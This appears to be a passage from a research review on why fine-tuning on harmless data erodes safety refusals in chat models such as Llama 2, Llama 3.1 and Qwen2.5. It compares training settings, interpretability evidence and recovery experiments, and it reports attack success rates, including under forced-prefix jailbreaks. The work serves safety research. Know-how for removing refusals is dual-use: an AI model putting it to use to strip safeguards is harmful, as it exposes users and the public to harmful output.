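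Kim and colleagues tried a simple way to limit how far the weights move from the original model, adding a penalty on large weight changes to the loss. The ASR fell only from 15.96% to 14.42% on Dolly and did not fall on Alpaca. The penalty may have been too weak, but it had some effect, since it lowered the MT-Bench scores on both datasets.

Every fine-tuning set that Peng and colleagues tested contained harmful examples, either alone or mixed with safe ones. They saved Llama 2's weights after each epoch of training on 100 harmful examples and found that the weights left the basin. Adding 100 safe examples kept the weights inside it. A model's average safety across the basin only roughly predicted how well it resisted harmful fine-tuning. Llama 2 averaged 85 out of 100 and Vicuna, another chat model, averaged 73, but after training on ten harmful examples, Llama 2 failed to refuse 85.2% of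 AdvBench requests and Vicuna 89.2%.

### Averaging the weights

The averaging method did better than any choice of settings. Kim and colleagues describe it as an *exponential moving average*, which blends the newest weights $\theta_t$ into a running average $\bar\theta_t$ after every step:

$$\bar\theta_t = m\,\bar\theta_{t-1} + (1-m)\,\theta_t.$$

The average starts at the original weights, and $m$ is the old average's share of the new one. They report their best results with $m = 0.25$, although their setup description gives 0.1.

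If a weight starts at 0 and training moves it to 1, 2 and 3, then with $m = 0.25$ the average moves to 0.75, 1.69 and 2.67. After three steps, the original value makes up $0.25^3$, or 1.6%, of the average, and after an epoch on Dolly its share is effectively zero. The average is then almost identical to the final model, so it should have lost its refusals too.

The results make more sense if each step averaged the new weights with the original ones and training continued from that average. The weight in the example would then go to 0.75, 1.31 and 1.73, and could never get past 3, however long training lasted. Averaging only every ten steps would make the limit ten times higher, which would fit the finding that averaging every five or ten steps left the ASR at about 12%. But this would also mean that the method works by keeping the weights very close to the original ones, and it is unclear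 how much the model can learn that way.

### Full training, LoRA and sharpness-aware training

Guo and colleagues compared three ways of training on Alpaca: changing all the weights, LoRA, and ASAM, which steers towards weights around which the loss is flat. The table shows the ASR on HEx-PHI and the score on the MMLU knowledge test for the released models, averaged over two runs.

| Model | Training | ASR, 100 examples | ASR, 5,000 examples | MMLU, 100 examples | MMLU, 5,000 examples |
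|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (before: ASR 6.2%, MMLU 68.6%) | All weights | 75.4% | 71.2% | 55.0% | 28.0% |
| | ASAM | 63.3% | 68.5% | 59.6% | 35.9% |
| | LoRA | 2.4% | 44.8% | 68.2% | 65.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B (before: ASR 7.3%, MMLU 74.3%) | All weights | 63.6% | 57.9% | 69.7% | 50.6% |
| | ASAM | 32.7% | 60.3% | 73.3% | 61.9% |
| | LoRA | 4.5% | 9.1% | 74.2% | 71.7% |

The MMLU scores strongly support Kim and colleagues. Training on a hundred everyday instructions should not lower a model's general knowledge score by 14 points, and after full training on 5,000 examples, Llama scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. Nobody would deploy a model this damaged, so these settings are a poor guide to what happens in careful fine-tuning.

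In the experiments by Wang, Hu and colleagues, by contrast, 100 unaltered Alpaca examples left the same Llama model's harmfulness score at the minimum.

The LoRA result at 5,000 examples is harder to explain by poor training settings. Llama lost only about three points on MMLU, and its score on the BoolQ reading test rose slightly, yet it answered 44.8% of the harmful requests. Training that preserves what a model knows can still remove many of its refusals. Qwen lost very little safety under the same LoRA settings, so the size of the effect also depends on the model.

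The three methods used different settings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the method. LoRA used larger batches and four times the learning rate of the others, while ASAM used smaller batches and so took twice as many steps as full training. With 100 examples, LoRA took at most 20 steps, and MMLU doesn't measure whether the model learned anything from those examples.

### Do gentler settings only teach the model less?

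A model that hardly changes will keep its refusals, so gentle settings are useful only if the model still learns its task. Kim and colleagues address this with MT-Bench scores. Compared with the default settings, the best settings gave a slightly higher score after fine-tuning on Dolly and a slightly lower one after fine-tuning on Alpaca.

These scores rule out the possibility that the tuned models refused harmful requests because they had stopped working, but they are too coarse to show that the models learned the same amount. MT-Bench measures general conversation, which the chat model could already do before fine-tuning, so a model that had learned nothing from Dolly might still score well. The table of main results also leaves out the original model. The paper reports two MT-Bench scores, 3.88 and 4.46, for what appears to be the same default run on Dolly, and the gap between them is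 larger than the gap between the scores for the default and best settings.

The tuned models do less well on a wider set of tests that includes jailbreaks and complex but harmless prompts, both from the WildJailbreak collection.

| Model, trained on Dolly | Settings | AdvBench ASR | WildJailbreak ASR | Score on harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Default | 15.96% | 57.50% | 80.48 |
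| | Best | 4.62% | 48.85% | 74.76 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Default | 63.46% | 83.10% | 88.57 |
| | Best | 13.27% | 66.70% | 80.00 |
| Phi-3 | Default | 49.04% | 79.95% | 82.86 |
| | Best | 18.27% | 65.65% | 77.62 |

Better settings cut the rate of failed refusals on AdvBench by a large factor for all three models, though Qwen and Phi still failed to refuse 13% and 18% of requests. The settings helped much less against jailbreaks. Without figures for the original models, it is unclear how much of the remaining jailbreak rate is due to fine-tuning. All three tuned models also scored five to nine points lower on harmless prompts, which counts against the claim that the added safety had no downside.

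Accuracy on the task itself is a better measure of learning. *DataRx* compares learning rates of $2 \times 10^{-5}$ and $2 \times 10^{-4}$ on seven tasks, from mathematics to translation, for Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. On most of the tasks, the higher rate reduced all three models' safety much more, but it also usually gave better accuracy. A company choosing its settings by accuracy would therefore tend to pick the higher, less safe rate. The lower rate did not always preserve safety. Mistral, which already gave unsafe answers to 65.5% of DirectHarm4 requests, became substantially less safe even at $2 \times 10^{-5}$. The study does not describe longer training at the lower rate, which might have closed the accuracy gap.

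Measuring accuracy can also reveal defences that work by preventing the model from learning. In *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, a separate group, Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), trained Llama 2 chat models on GSM8K with several published defences and measured the average ASR over plain requests and three kinds of jailbreak.

| Method | 7B: ASR | 7B: problems solved | 13B: ASR | 13B: problems solved |
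|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary full training | 20.8% | 41.2% | 10.0% | 45.9% |
| AsFT (penalises moves away from the alignment direction) | 5.3% | 19.7% | 0.9% | 28.4% |
| SafeDelta (edits the weights after training) | 5.6% | 19.8% | 1.0% | 28.4% |
| WSR-Tune (their own method) | 6.9% | 39.0% | 1.4% | 49.6% |

AsFT and SafeDelta have low attack success rates (ASR), but their 7B models solved less than half as many arithmetic problems as the 7B model with ordinary training. WSR-Tune rewrites each weight matrix in coordinates based on the model's activations on refusals, then freezes the 10% of entries that matter most for refusing. It kept nearly all the accuracy in the smaller model and improved it in the larger one. A model can therefore learn arithmetic and still refuse harmful requests, but WSR-Tune needs safety data, and its results don't establish that a better learning rate would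 do the same.

The mathematics results of Vishnubhotla and colleagues come closest to a direct answer, because the versions that solved the most problems had lost little or no safety. The missing test would train one model at several learning rates until every version reached the same accuracy, and then compare their refusals.

### Larger models

Kim and colleagues tested models with up to 7 billion weights. Larger models may lose less safety, since Peng and colleagues found that the safety basin widens with model size. But He and colleagues found that random Alpaca examples did about twice as much damage to the 13-billion-weight Llama 2 as to the smaller version.

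Two other studies suggest that moderate settings are not always enough. According to *RefusalGuard* (2026), standard LoRA training on GSM8K still made Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B substantially less safe, though less so than harmful data did. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) describes an attempt to make models safer by training them on a stronger model's answers to jailbreak prompts. The training made them less safe instead, and no learning rate between $1 \times 10^{-5}$ and $2 \times 10^{-4}$ produced a net improvement. The same loss appeared in Llama 2 13B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 14B. Because the training requests were harmful, the result is better evidence of the limits of tuning the learning rate than of the effects of ordinary customer data.

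## Is refusal erased or overridden?

A model that has stopped refusing may have lost what it learned in safety training, or it may have retained it but comply anyway. If fine-tuning erases refusal, internal signs of refusal should disappear, and the model should need about as much data to relearn it as it did to learn it the first time. If fine-tuning only overrides refusal, those signs should remain, and a small intervention should make the model refuse the same requests as before.

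A request's *refusal margin* is the model's score for refusing minus its score for complying. The model refuses when the margin is positive. In a made-up example, overriding lowers every margin by 6, while erasure sets every margin to −6. A little safety training then adds 7 to every margin.

| Request | Original model | Overridden | Overridden, plus 7 | Erased | Erased, plus 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
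| Write ransomware | 5 | −1 | 6 | −6 | 1 |
| Kill a frozen program | −3 | −9 | −2 | −6 | 1 |
| Suggest a soup recipe | −8 | −14 | −7 | −6 | 1 |

After the push, both models refuse to write ransomware, so both have an attack success rate (ASR) of 0%. But the model whose refusal was erased also refuses to suggest a soup recipe. A recovery experiment therefore also needs to measure refusals of harmless requests.

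Safety training may change a model so little that there isn't much to erase. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* reports that, on synthetic tasks, three common methods of safety training make only minimal changes to the weights of a model's feed-forward blocks. These changes separate unsafe inputs from safe ones by moving the unsafe inputs into directions that the weights map to zero. Such a small change could be easy both to undo and to make again.

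### The refusal signal inside the network

Guo and colleagues looked for signs of refusal in the Llama 3.1 8B model they had trained on about 10,000 extra safety examples. They compared the model before and after the 25 steps of fine-tuning on Alpaca that raised its ASR from 0% to 59.6%.

A language model passes a vector from layer to layer and normally turns only the last one into scores for the next token. The *logit lens* reads intermediate layers as if they were the output:

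$$z_\ell = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell).$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$ at the position where the answer begins, $\mathrm{norm}$ rescales it, and the matrix $W_U$ gives every token a score. Guo and colleagues took the highest score among a set of refusal tokens, subtracted the highest score among a set of compliance tokens, and averaged the difference over harmful requests.

Before the Alpaca training, the refusal score grew through the late layers and overtook the compliance score near the output. Afterwards, the refusal score still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and ended higher, so on average the refusal score never overtook it.

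Overriding predicts this pattern, but the pattern could have other causes. The fine-tuned model still gave safe answers to about 40% of HEx-PHI requests, so part of the average refusal signal could come from requests it still refuses. Some words that begin refusals, such as "I", also begin ordinary answers, so the score could rise for reasons unrelated to refusal. Plotting the same curves for harmless requests would test this.

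### What patching the last layer can show

The logit lens only observes the model, so Guo and colleagues also intervened with *activation patching*. They ran the aligned and fine-tuned models on the same harmful request, copied the aligned model's vector after one layer into the fine-tuned model, and let the remaining layers finish the computation. They measured the effect as the share of the lost margin that came back:

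$$\text{effect} = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{tuned}}}{m_{\text{aligned}} - m_{\text{tuned}}}.$$

Patching the last layer from the aligned model into the fine-tuned one had an effect of 96.9%. If the aligned model's margin were 8 and the fine-tuned model's −4, an effect of about 97% would raise the fine-tuned model's margin to 7.6. The reverse patch turned the aligned model's margin negative.

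Guo and colleagues conclude that the last layer's computation is the dominant cause of the change, but this result cannot establish that. Only the rescaling and $W_U$ come after the last layer, and 25 steps of training probably change them very little. The patched model is therefore almost certain to reproduce the aligned model's scores, wherever in the network the damage began.

Patches at earlier layers are more informative. Their effect grew with depth, which suggests that much of the change happens in the later layers. But Guo and colleagues patched only the position where the answer begins, so later layers could still draw on the fine-tuned model's own vectors for the words of the request. A better test would be to copy the aligned model's last-layer weights, instead of its activations, into the fine-tuned model.

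### Recovery from a few examples

Refusals came back quickly with safety training. In both the Llama and the Qwen models, ten safety examples were enough to bring the attack success rate to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 benign examples, and fifty were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. With the recovery settings that Guo and colleagues report, ten examples amount to about ten training steps, at a fifth of the learning rate used for the benign fine-tuning.

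However, they did not measure refusals of harmless requests. They tested the recovered models on MMLU, BoolQ and a set of school science questions. Researchers normally score these tests by comparing the probabilities of the possible answers, so a model that refused every request in conversation could still do well. After recovery from full training on 5,000 examples, BoolQ scores fell by 10.6 points for Llama and 13.0 for Qwen in the versions with 10,000 extra safety examples. Blanket refusal is one plausible cause, since training on refusals alone made a model refuse every ordinary request in the Safety Offset experiments.

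Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Safety at One Shot*. They fine-tuned three models on harmless tasks, then trained each for ten epochs on a single example of refusing a request to bypass security checks. They chose this example from 256 candidates. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on harmful requests after each stage, as judged by a HarmBench classifier.

| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
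|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1.5% | 23.6% | 12.1% |
| SQL Create Context | 18.5%, then 0% | 34.5%, then 17.0% | 27.0%, then 9.7% |
| GSM8K | 7.6%, then 0% | 29.4%, then 16.4% | 14.5%, then 9.1% |
| SamSum | 30.9%, then 0% | 45.2%, then 18.5% | 33.9%, then 10.3% |

These models had not learned to refuse everything. Llama's accuracy on GSM8K stayed at 84.9%, and a model that refused arithmetic problems would have scored close to zero. A Llama 2 model trained on database queries also kept its MT-Bench score for general conversation. The models may still have refused more harmless requests that look harmful, which none of these tests measures.

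The repair seems to have added some refusal, because all nine recovered rates are lower than the original model's. Restoration alone would have returned the models to where they started, as replaying old output scores roughly did in Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiments. The wording of one answer also suggests new learning. After repair, a Llama model trained on mathematics and harmful examples refused to help with a bomb and added advice to follow safety guidelines, much like the single example used to repair it. The original model had instead explained that such devices are illegal and dangerous.

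One example about security checks cannot teach a model which other requests are harmful, so the ability to recognise them must have survived fine-tuning. But the model may have acquired that ability in pretraining, in which case fine-tuning could have erased the link between recognising harm and refusing, and the single example could have created a new link.

The same doubt applies to recovery without training. Guo and colleagues made the fine-tuned Llama models begin their answers with a refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry". This cut the ASR from 85.7% to 34.9% in the model with 256 extra safety examples, and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the one with about 10,000. They argue that the models must still have knowledge about safety, because a fixed phrase adds none. However, Qi, Panda and colleagues found that a refusal opening worked almost as well in the pretrained Llama 2, which had never had safety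 training. The difference between the two fine-tuned models does suggest that some effect of the additional safety training survived.

Showing that quick recovery depends on surviving safety training would require comparing it with first-time learning. Hsiung and colleagues' pretrained Llama 2 was still far from safe after training on 1,000 safety examples, which suggests a large difference. But they mixed those examples with ordinary conversations, whereas the recovery experiments used refusals alone. A fair control would take a chat model that had never learned to refuse and train it on the same ten examples.

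### Recovery without training on refusals

In their curvature study, Bach and colleagues restored safety without showing the model any refusals. They fine-tuned models on Dolly, then increased the loss on 50 harmful prompts while trying to leave the loss on Dolly almost unchanged. The basic update is

$$\Delta\theta = H_{\text{retain}}^{-1}\,\nabla L_{\text{harm}},$$

where $L_{\text{harm}}$ is the loss on the harmful prompts and $H_{\text{retain}}$ is the curvature of the loss on the data whose performance they want to preserve. Multiplying by the inverse keeps the step small in directions to which that performance is sensitive. The table gives the share of harmful AdvBench answers.

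| Model | Fine-tuning | Original | Fine-tuned | Restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | LoRA | 1.4% | 25.5% | 3.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | LoRA | 0% | 24.7% | 1.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | LoRA | 0% | 21.4% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | All weights | 1.4% | 42.0% | 10.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | All weights | 0% | 52.0% | 22.5% |

Bach and colleagues attribute this to the loss landscape for harmful content, which fine-tuning preserves. Besides comparing curvature, they measured the loss on each text before and after fine-tuning and correlated the two sets of losses. The correlation was between 0.85 and 0.99 for harmful content, but between −0.47 and 0.86 for general instructions, code, medical questions and reading comprehension. They infer that fine-tuning moves safety behaviour to less influential regions of weight space without erasing it.

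The correlations only weakly support that because, like the curvature comparison, they do not measure refusals. The restoration would be stronger evidence, but it may work partly by reversing the fine-tuning, because each update also shrinks the LoRA weights towards zero, and at zero the model is the original aligned model again. Consistent with this, the restored Qwen model's losses on Dolly became more like the original model's, with the correlation rising from 0.01 to 0.46. Plain gradient ascent raised the loss on harmful text even further but left Llama 3.1's harmful rate at 24.5%. The restoration was also much less complete after full-parameter training, where shrinking the weights does not lead back to the aligned model.

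The restored refusals were also easier to get around than the original model's. When Bach and colleagues forced each model to begin its answer with the first four tokens of a harmful one, the original Llama 3.1 model had an ASR of 47.4%, the fine-tuned model 78.4% and the restored model 63.0%. Restoration undid 93% of the damage on plain requests but only half of it under this attack. At least with this method, part of the effect of safety training did not come back. Bach and colleagues do not report how often the restored model refused harmless requests.

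### Spurious forgetting

Other skills can seem lost and then return quickly. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, distinguish a model's underlying knowledge from its *task alignment*, the ability to apply that knowledge to a task. They call forgetting spurious when the model loses only its task alignment.

In the safety experiment, training the Llama 2 chat model on ten obedience examples like those used by Qi and colleagues reduced its safety on AdvBench from 100% to 0%. Training it on ten refusals written by the original model then raised its safety to about 99%. As in the other recovery experiments, the model could have learned to refuse from those ten examples.

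Their experiment with invented biographies avoids that problem. They trained a model on facts about 100,000 fictitious people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. They then retrained the model on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half, and it answered nearly all of them correctly. When they did the same after all the training on new people, it still answered 96% correctly. Nobody can work out one person's birthday from another's, so the model must have kept the facts.

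Refusal has no obvious equivalent of the withheld half, because much the same answer suits every harmful request. The closest equivalent would be the original model's exact pattern of refusals on borderline requests, such as those for financial advice or political campaigning. Researchers could retrain the fine-tuned model on ten clear-cut refusals and check whether the same pattern returned. If it did, and a model that had never learned to refuse showed a different pattern after the same training, the original pattern must have survived fine-tuning.

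Zheng and colleagues trace the change to the bottom layers, and keeping those layers fixed raised accuracy on old tasks from 11% to 44% in the biography experiments. Guo and colleagues trace the change to the last layers. Both findings could be right, because a change that starts at the bottom affects every later layer, and a patch to the last layers would repair it. *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) connects spurious forgetting to the first few answer tokens and argues that retraining only the output layers can reverse it.

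Forgetting can also be partly reversible and partly permanent. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, trained a transformer on two sets of invented biographies and then on new ones whose answers overlapped with those of only one set. Recall of the other set collapsed, partly recovered although its facts never reappeared, and then slowly declined. In a simplified model of this process, the internal vector $h$ of every old fact moves in the same direction:

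$$\frac{dh}{dt} \approx -\alpha\,\bar\delta.$$

Here $\alpha$ measures how much the inputs for different facts have in common, and $\bar\delta$ is the average gradient of the loss on the new facts with respect to their internal vectors. A common shift hides the old facts but preserves the differences between them, as in the overriding case in the first table. Changes specific to each fact build up more slowly and cause lasting loss. In the transformer, subtracting the common shift eliminated the collapse.

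Palit and colleagues studied facts rather than refusals, but a shift common to harmful and harmless requests would fit the *DataShield* finding that activations move towards compliance while the two kinds of request remain separable. To test this, researchers could subtract the average shift from a fine-tuned model's activations and count how often it refuses each kind.

Refusal recovers quickly, which makes complete erasure unlikely, particularly after short benign training. Quick recovery is consistent with the forgetting view, because catastrophic forgetting means the loss of a behaviour, whether or not the model still stores what produced it. If the fine-tuning data contains no examples of refusal, the tendency to comply can become stronger than the tendency to refuse without anything being deleted. Mixing in such examples, known as rehearsal, would still prevent the loss.

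## Does the choice of data matter, or does any training do it?

Leaving out particular examples should keep a model safe if those examples cause the loss of refusals, but it should make little difference if any update to the weights has that effect. The filtering experiments described earlier had mixed results: removing the riskiest fifth of a dataset prevented between almost none and most of the damage. The remaining four fifths still contained many examples of middling risk, so training only on the examples ranked safest is a stricter test.

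### Training on the lowest-ranked examples

Guo and colleagues ran this test on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They ranked the Alpaca examples by similarity to harmful gradients and, separately, by Guan and colleagues' outlier method. They then trained all the weights for 25 steps on either the 100 lowest-ranked examples from one of the rankings or 100 random examples. The table gives the ASR on HEx-PHI.

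| Added safety examples | Before | Random 100 | Least similar to harmful data | Least outlying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 76.2% | 52.7% | 66.7% |
| 256 | 0% | 83.0% | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| About 10,000 | 0% | 63.4% | 54.6% | 70.6% |

Choosing the examples least similar to harmful data prevented about a third of the rise in the first two models and 14% of it in the third. The outlier ranking did less well. In the model with the most safety training, the examples this ranking rated as safe did more damage than random ones, although the paper reports the same overall trend for both rankings. The outlier ranking offered that model no protection, but the seven-point difference could be chance, because the results for random examples differ by up to four points from the paper's main results, given earlier, which should come from the same experiment.

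Guo and colleagues reasonably conclude from the table that resemblance to harmful data affects how much safety a model loses but is not necessary for the loss. They also write that high-ranked, low-ranked and random examples all break safety to a comparable degree, but they report no results for the high-ranked ones. Those results matter because, if the highest-ranked examples did no more damage than the lowest-ranked, the rankings do not identify safer examples for this model.

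The outlier ranking may fail here because of the optimizer. The ranking puts examples with small gradients last, and these would hardly move the weights under plain gradient descent. But if Guo and colleagues used AdamW, as most researchers do, their lowest-ranked examples could have moved the weights almost as far as examples with large gradients, because AdamW divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient.

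### Why the result on Llama 2 was so different

When He and colleagues trained the Llama 2 chat model on their 100 lowest-ranked Alpaca examples, its attack success rate (ASR) was 3.8%, compared with 13.0% for random examples. Training used the same number of epochs, batch size and learning rate for both groups, so the nominal settings cannot explain the gap between 3.8% and 52.7%.

The ranking method explains part of the difference. The 3.8% comes from the two-sided score, but Guo and colleagues describe a one-sided score, so the newer experiment did not test the ranking that had worked. With a one-sided score, the bottom 100 examples in the Llama 2 experiments gave 53.1%, almost exactly the figure for Llama 3.1. The close match is probably a coincidence, since the bottom 100 were four times as damaging as random examples on Llama 2 but less damaging than random examples on Llama 3.1.

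The test requests also differ, since He and colleagues used AdvBench instead of HEx-PHI. This probably matters less than it seems, because Guan and colleagues tested Llama 2 on HEx-PHI and found that fine-tuning it on random Alpaca examples left its mean harmfulness score at about the original level.

The damage also depends on the model, even when the training settings are the same. On the same AdvBench test, He and colleagues found that random Alpaca examples did about twice as much damage to Llama 3 8B as to Llama 2 7B. The same learning rate may be harsher for a newer model. Llama 3.1 lost almost 14 points on the MMLU knowledge test after training on 100 random examples, whereas Llama 2 became slightly better at arithmetic after training on 100 arithmetic problems. For Gemma 7B, He and colleagues lowered the learning rate to $2 \times 10^{-5}$, but random Alpaca examples still did more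 damage to it than to any of their Llama models.

Llama 3.1 can stay safe when the data is ranked better and the training is gentler. In the *DataShield* experiments, LoRA training on the 1,000 Alpaca examples that the two-sided score ranked lowest made the model safer, while training on random examples made it less safe. A cruder ranking combined with harsher training most likely explains the high rates that Guo and colleagues found.

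### Harmless datasets with opposite effects

Training on Orca, a popular collection of instructions and answers from Microsoft Research, seems to do no damage to safety. Kim and colleagues trained the Llama 2 chat model on samples of it, using the same default settings as for Dolly and Alpaca. ASR is the attack success rate on AdvBench, and the last column gives each dataset's similarity to an open-source safety dataset, on a scale from 0 to 1.

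| Training data | Examples | ASR | MT-Bench | Similarity to safety data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | 14,400 | 15.96% | 3.88 | 0.002 |
| Alpaca | 49,800 | 18.46% | 4.98 | 0.005 |
| Orca | 15,000 | 0% | 4.83 | 0.013 |
| Orca | 50,000 | 0.19% | 5.04 | 0.013 |

The Orca result complicates the paper's main argument. Kim and colleagues blame the default settings for the damage from Dolly and Alpaca, but the same settings did no damage with Orca, so poor settings cannot be enough on their own to cause it.

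Orca differs from the other two datasets in several ways, and the paper does not test which matters. Its answers are long explanations, many of them written by GPT-4, which had also had safety training. They are probably closer than Dolly's answers to what Llama 2 chat would write. Yang and colleagues' rewriting experiment suggests that answers in a model's own style do less damage. Measuring the probability that the original model assigns to each dataset's answers would test this explanation without any training.

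Orca also pairs its requests with system prompts, many of which ask for a detailed explanation. Kim and colleagues do not say whether they kept these prompts. If they trained the model with the prompts and then tested it on harmful requests without them, the change could have preserved its refusals, as it did in some of Lyu and colleagues' experiments.

A third possibility is that Orca contains refusals, since GPT-4 declines some requests. Even a few refusals might be enough to protect a model, because 50 stored safety examples protected Alssum and colleagues' model even from partly harmful data. The smaller Orca sample would contain 50 refusals if one in every 300 answers were a refusal. The paper does not report checking for them.

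The scoring may also make the model trained on Orca look safer than it is. For this experiment, Kim and colleagues report only a keyword count, which treats an answer as safe if it contains a listed phrase. The list includes "illegal" and "As an", and a long answer is more likely to contain one of these phrases by chance. Still, this is unlikely to explain a rate of zero. If the model trained on Orca had complied as often as the one trained on Dolly, all 83 of its harmful answers would have had to contain a listed phrase. Even if each had a 95% chance of containing one, that would happen only about 1% of the time. It would be more likely if the model had learned to begin nearly every answer with something like "As an AI assistant", but scoring the answers with a second judge would quickly reveal that.

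At the other extreme, a small set of harmless lists can do more damage than a whole dataset. Hsiung and colleagues took models they had aligned themselves and fine-tuned them on 100 list-format examples from Alpaca, for 25 steps at a learning rate of $1 \times 10^{-5}$. They also fine-tuned copies on all of Alpaca, for about 2,400 steps at twice the learning rate. The table shows the share of unsafe answers to HEx-PHI for models aligned on all 7,774 safety examples.

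| Model | Before | 100 lists | All of Alpaca | SamSum dialogue summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.3% | 69.7% | 32.3% | 29.7% |
| Llama 2 13B | 9.0% | 67.7% | 38.0% | 53.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 20.7% | 71.7% | 65.7% | 71.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8.3% | 58.0% | 63.0% | 52.3% |

For the two Llama models, training for a hundredth as many steps at half the learning rate did about twice the damage. That is hard to explain if only the amount of training matters. However, no run used 100 random examples at the same settings, so part of the effect could come from repeating a tiny dataset. In the last two columns, Alpaca and SamSum used the same learning rate, batch size and number of epochs, but which of them did more damage depended on the model.

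These results agree with those of Wang and colleagues for Safety Offset Learning, where different harmless datasets reduced safety by very different amounts under the same settings. Their datasets were artificial, whereas Orca and the lists are ordinary data.

### Does similarity to safety data help or hurt?

Orca was the safest of the three datasets that Kim and colleagues tested and the most similar to safety data. They suggest that such similarity may make a dataset safe, but Orca's similarity was 0.013, which they consider too low to be the full explanation. Hsiung and colleagues conclude the opposite, that similarity to the safety data makes refusals easier to lose.

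The two findings do not strictly contradict each other, because Hsiung and colleagues varied the safety examples and Kim and colleagues varied the fine-tuning data. A set of safety examples could be a poor choice for a particular task even if the tasks closest to safety data are the least harmful.

The similarity values are also too weak to support a conclusion. They come from *centred kernel alignment* (CKA), whose simplest version is

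$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}.$$

Each row of $X$ and $Y$ is the representation of one example, with the average subtracted, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Researchers designed the measure to compare how two networks represent the same inputs, so row 5 of $X$ and row 5 of $Y$ should belong to the same input. Two different datasets have no such pairing. Pairing $n$ unrelated examples at random gives an expected value of about $D/n$, where $D$ is roughly the number of dimensions over which the representations spread. With 1,000 pairs and $D = 10$, that is 0.01. Values between 0.002 and 0.013 could therefore come from chance alone, and the paper does not describe how it paired the examples or how many it used.

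Even if the similarity values are accurate, they do not match the safety results. Alpaca is more similar to the safety data than Dolly is, but fine-tuning on it leads to a slightly higher attack success rate (ASR).

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, offer a theory that favours the view that overlap is harmful. They consider a developer who minimises the loss on the new data plus $\lambda$ times the loss on a safety dataset. They prove that the extra loss on the new data, compared with the lowest possible, is at most

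$$\lambda \sum_{x} q(x)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\mu_{\text{safe}}(x)\,\|\,\mu_{\text{new}}(x)\big).$$

The sum covers only requests that appear in both datasets. Here $q(x)$ is how common request $x$ is in the safety data, and the two $\mu$ terms are the distributions of target answers. If no request appears in both datasets, the bound is zero. It is also zero if the datasets answer every shared request in the same way, so overlap is a problem only when the answers disagree.

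This suggests that similarity to the safety examples could either weaken or preserve refusals. New data should weaken refusals if only their requests resemble those in the safety examples, and preserve refusals if their answers do too. A measure that uses a single representation of each whole example, as Hsiung and colleagues' does, cannot distinguish the two cases.

The theorem does not cover benign fine-tuning. Its proof compares the trained model with one that gives the new answers to the new requests and the safe answers to all others. It assumes that such a model is available, meaning that learning to answer one request need not affect the answer to another. Benign fine-tuning is a problem because learning to answer harmless requests does affect the answers to harmful ones. Since harmless datasets and collections of harmful requests share no requests, the theorem predicts no conflict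 between them. The experiments do not fill this gap either, because Chen and colleagues used Orca as a stand-in for safety data and measured losses, not refusals.

### A possible reconciliation

Harsh training may damage refusals almost regardless of the data, while whether gentler training damages them may depend on the data used. This explanation would reconcile the evidence, but it is an inference from separate studies, none of which set out to test it.

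A made-up example shows why both could be true of the same model. Suppose each unit of training lowers the model's refusal margin by 1 if the examples are low-risk and by 3 if they are high-risk. Let the share of harmful answers be $\sigma(d - 5)$, where $\sigma$ is the same function as before and $d$ is the total drop in the margin.

| Amount of training | Low-risk examples | High-risk examples |
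|---|---|---|
| 0.5 units | 1% | 3% |
| 2 units | 5% | 73% |
| 7 units | 88% | 100% |

The choice of data matters mainly at moderate amounts of training. Whatever the examples, the model keeps its refusals after very little training and loses them after a lot. A researcher who tested only moderate amounts would conclude that the data are decisive, while one who tested only large amounts would conclude that any training removes refusals.

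The batch-size comparison by He and colleagues, mentioned earlier, supports the same conclusion when it includes the highest-ranked examples. Each run was one epoch on 100 examples.

| Batch size | Steps | Highest-ranked | Lowest-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 48.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 10 | 55.8% | 23.5% |

Training with smaller batches and twice as many steps tripled the rate for the supposedly safe examples but barely changed it for the dangerous ones, so the gap narrowed from 41.5 to 32.3 points. Each result appears to come from a single run, so the narrowing could be noise.

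Kim and colleagues provide a case for the top row. They trained Llama 2 on the ten examples of obedience that Qi and colleagues had written. With default settings, the attack success rate was 45.77%, the highest for any of their datasets. With the best settings, which made training gentler, it was 0%, the lowest even compared with Dolly and Alpaca under their own best settings. The model's MT-Bench score was 3.03 with both settings, so we can't tell from it how much the model learned from the ten examples.

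One weakness of the reconciliation is that "harsh" needs a definition that does not depend on the loss of refusals. Guo and colleagues used the same nominal settings as He and colleagues, yet the reconciliation works only if those settings count as moderate for Llama 2 and harsh for Llama 3.1. Unless researchers measure harshness separately, for instance by the drop in MMLU, the theory can fit any result.

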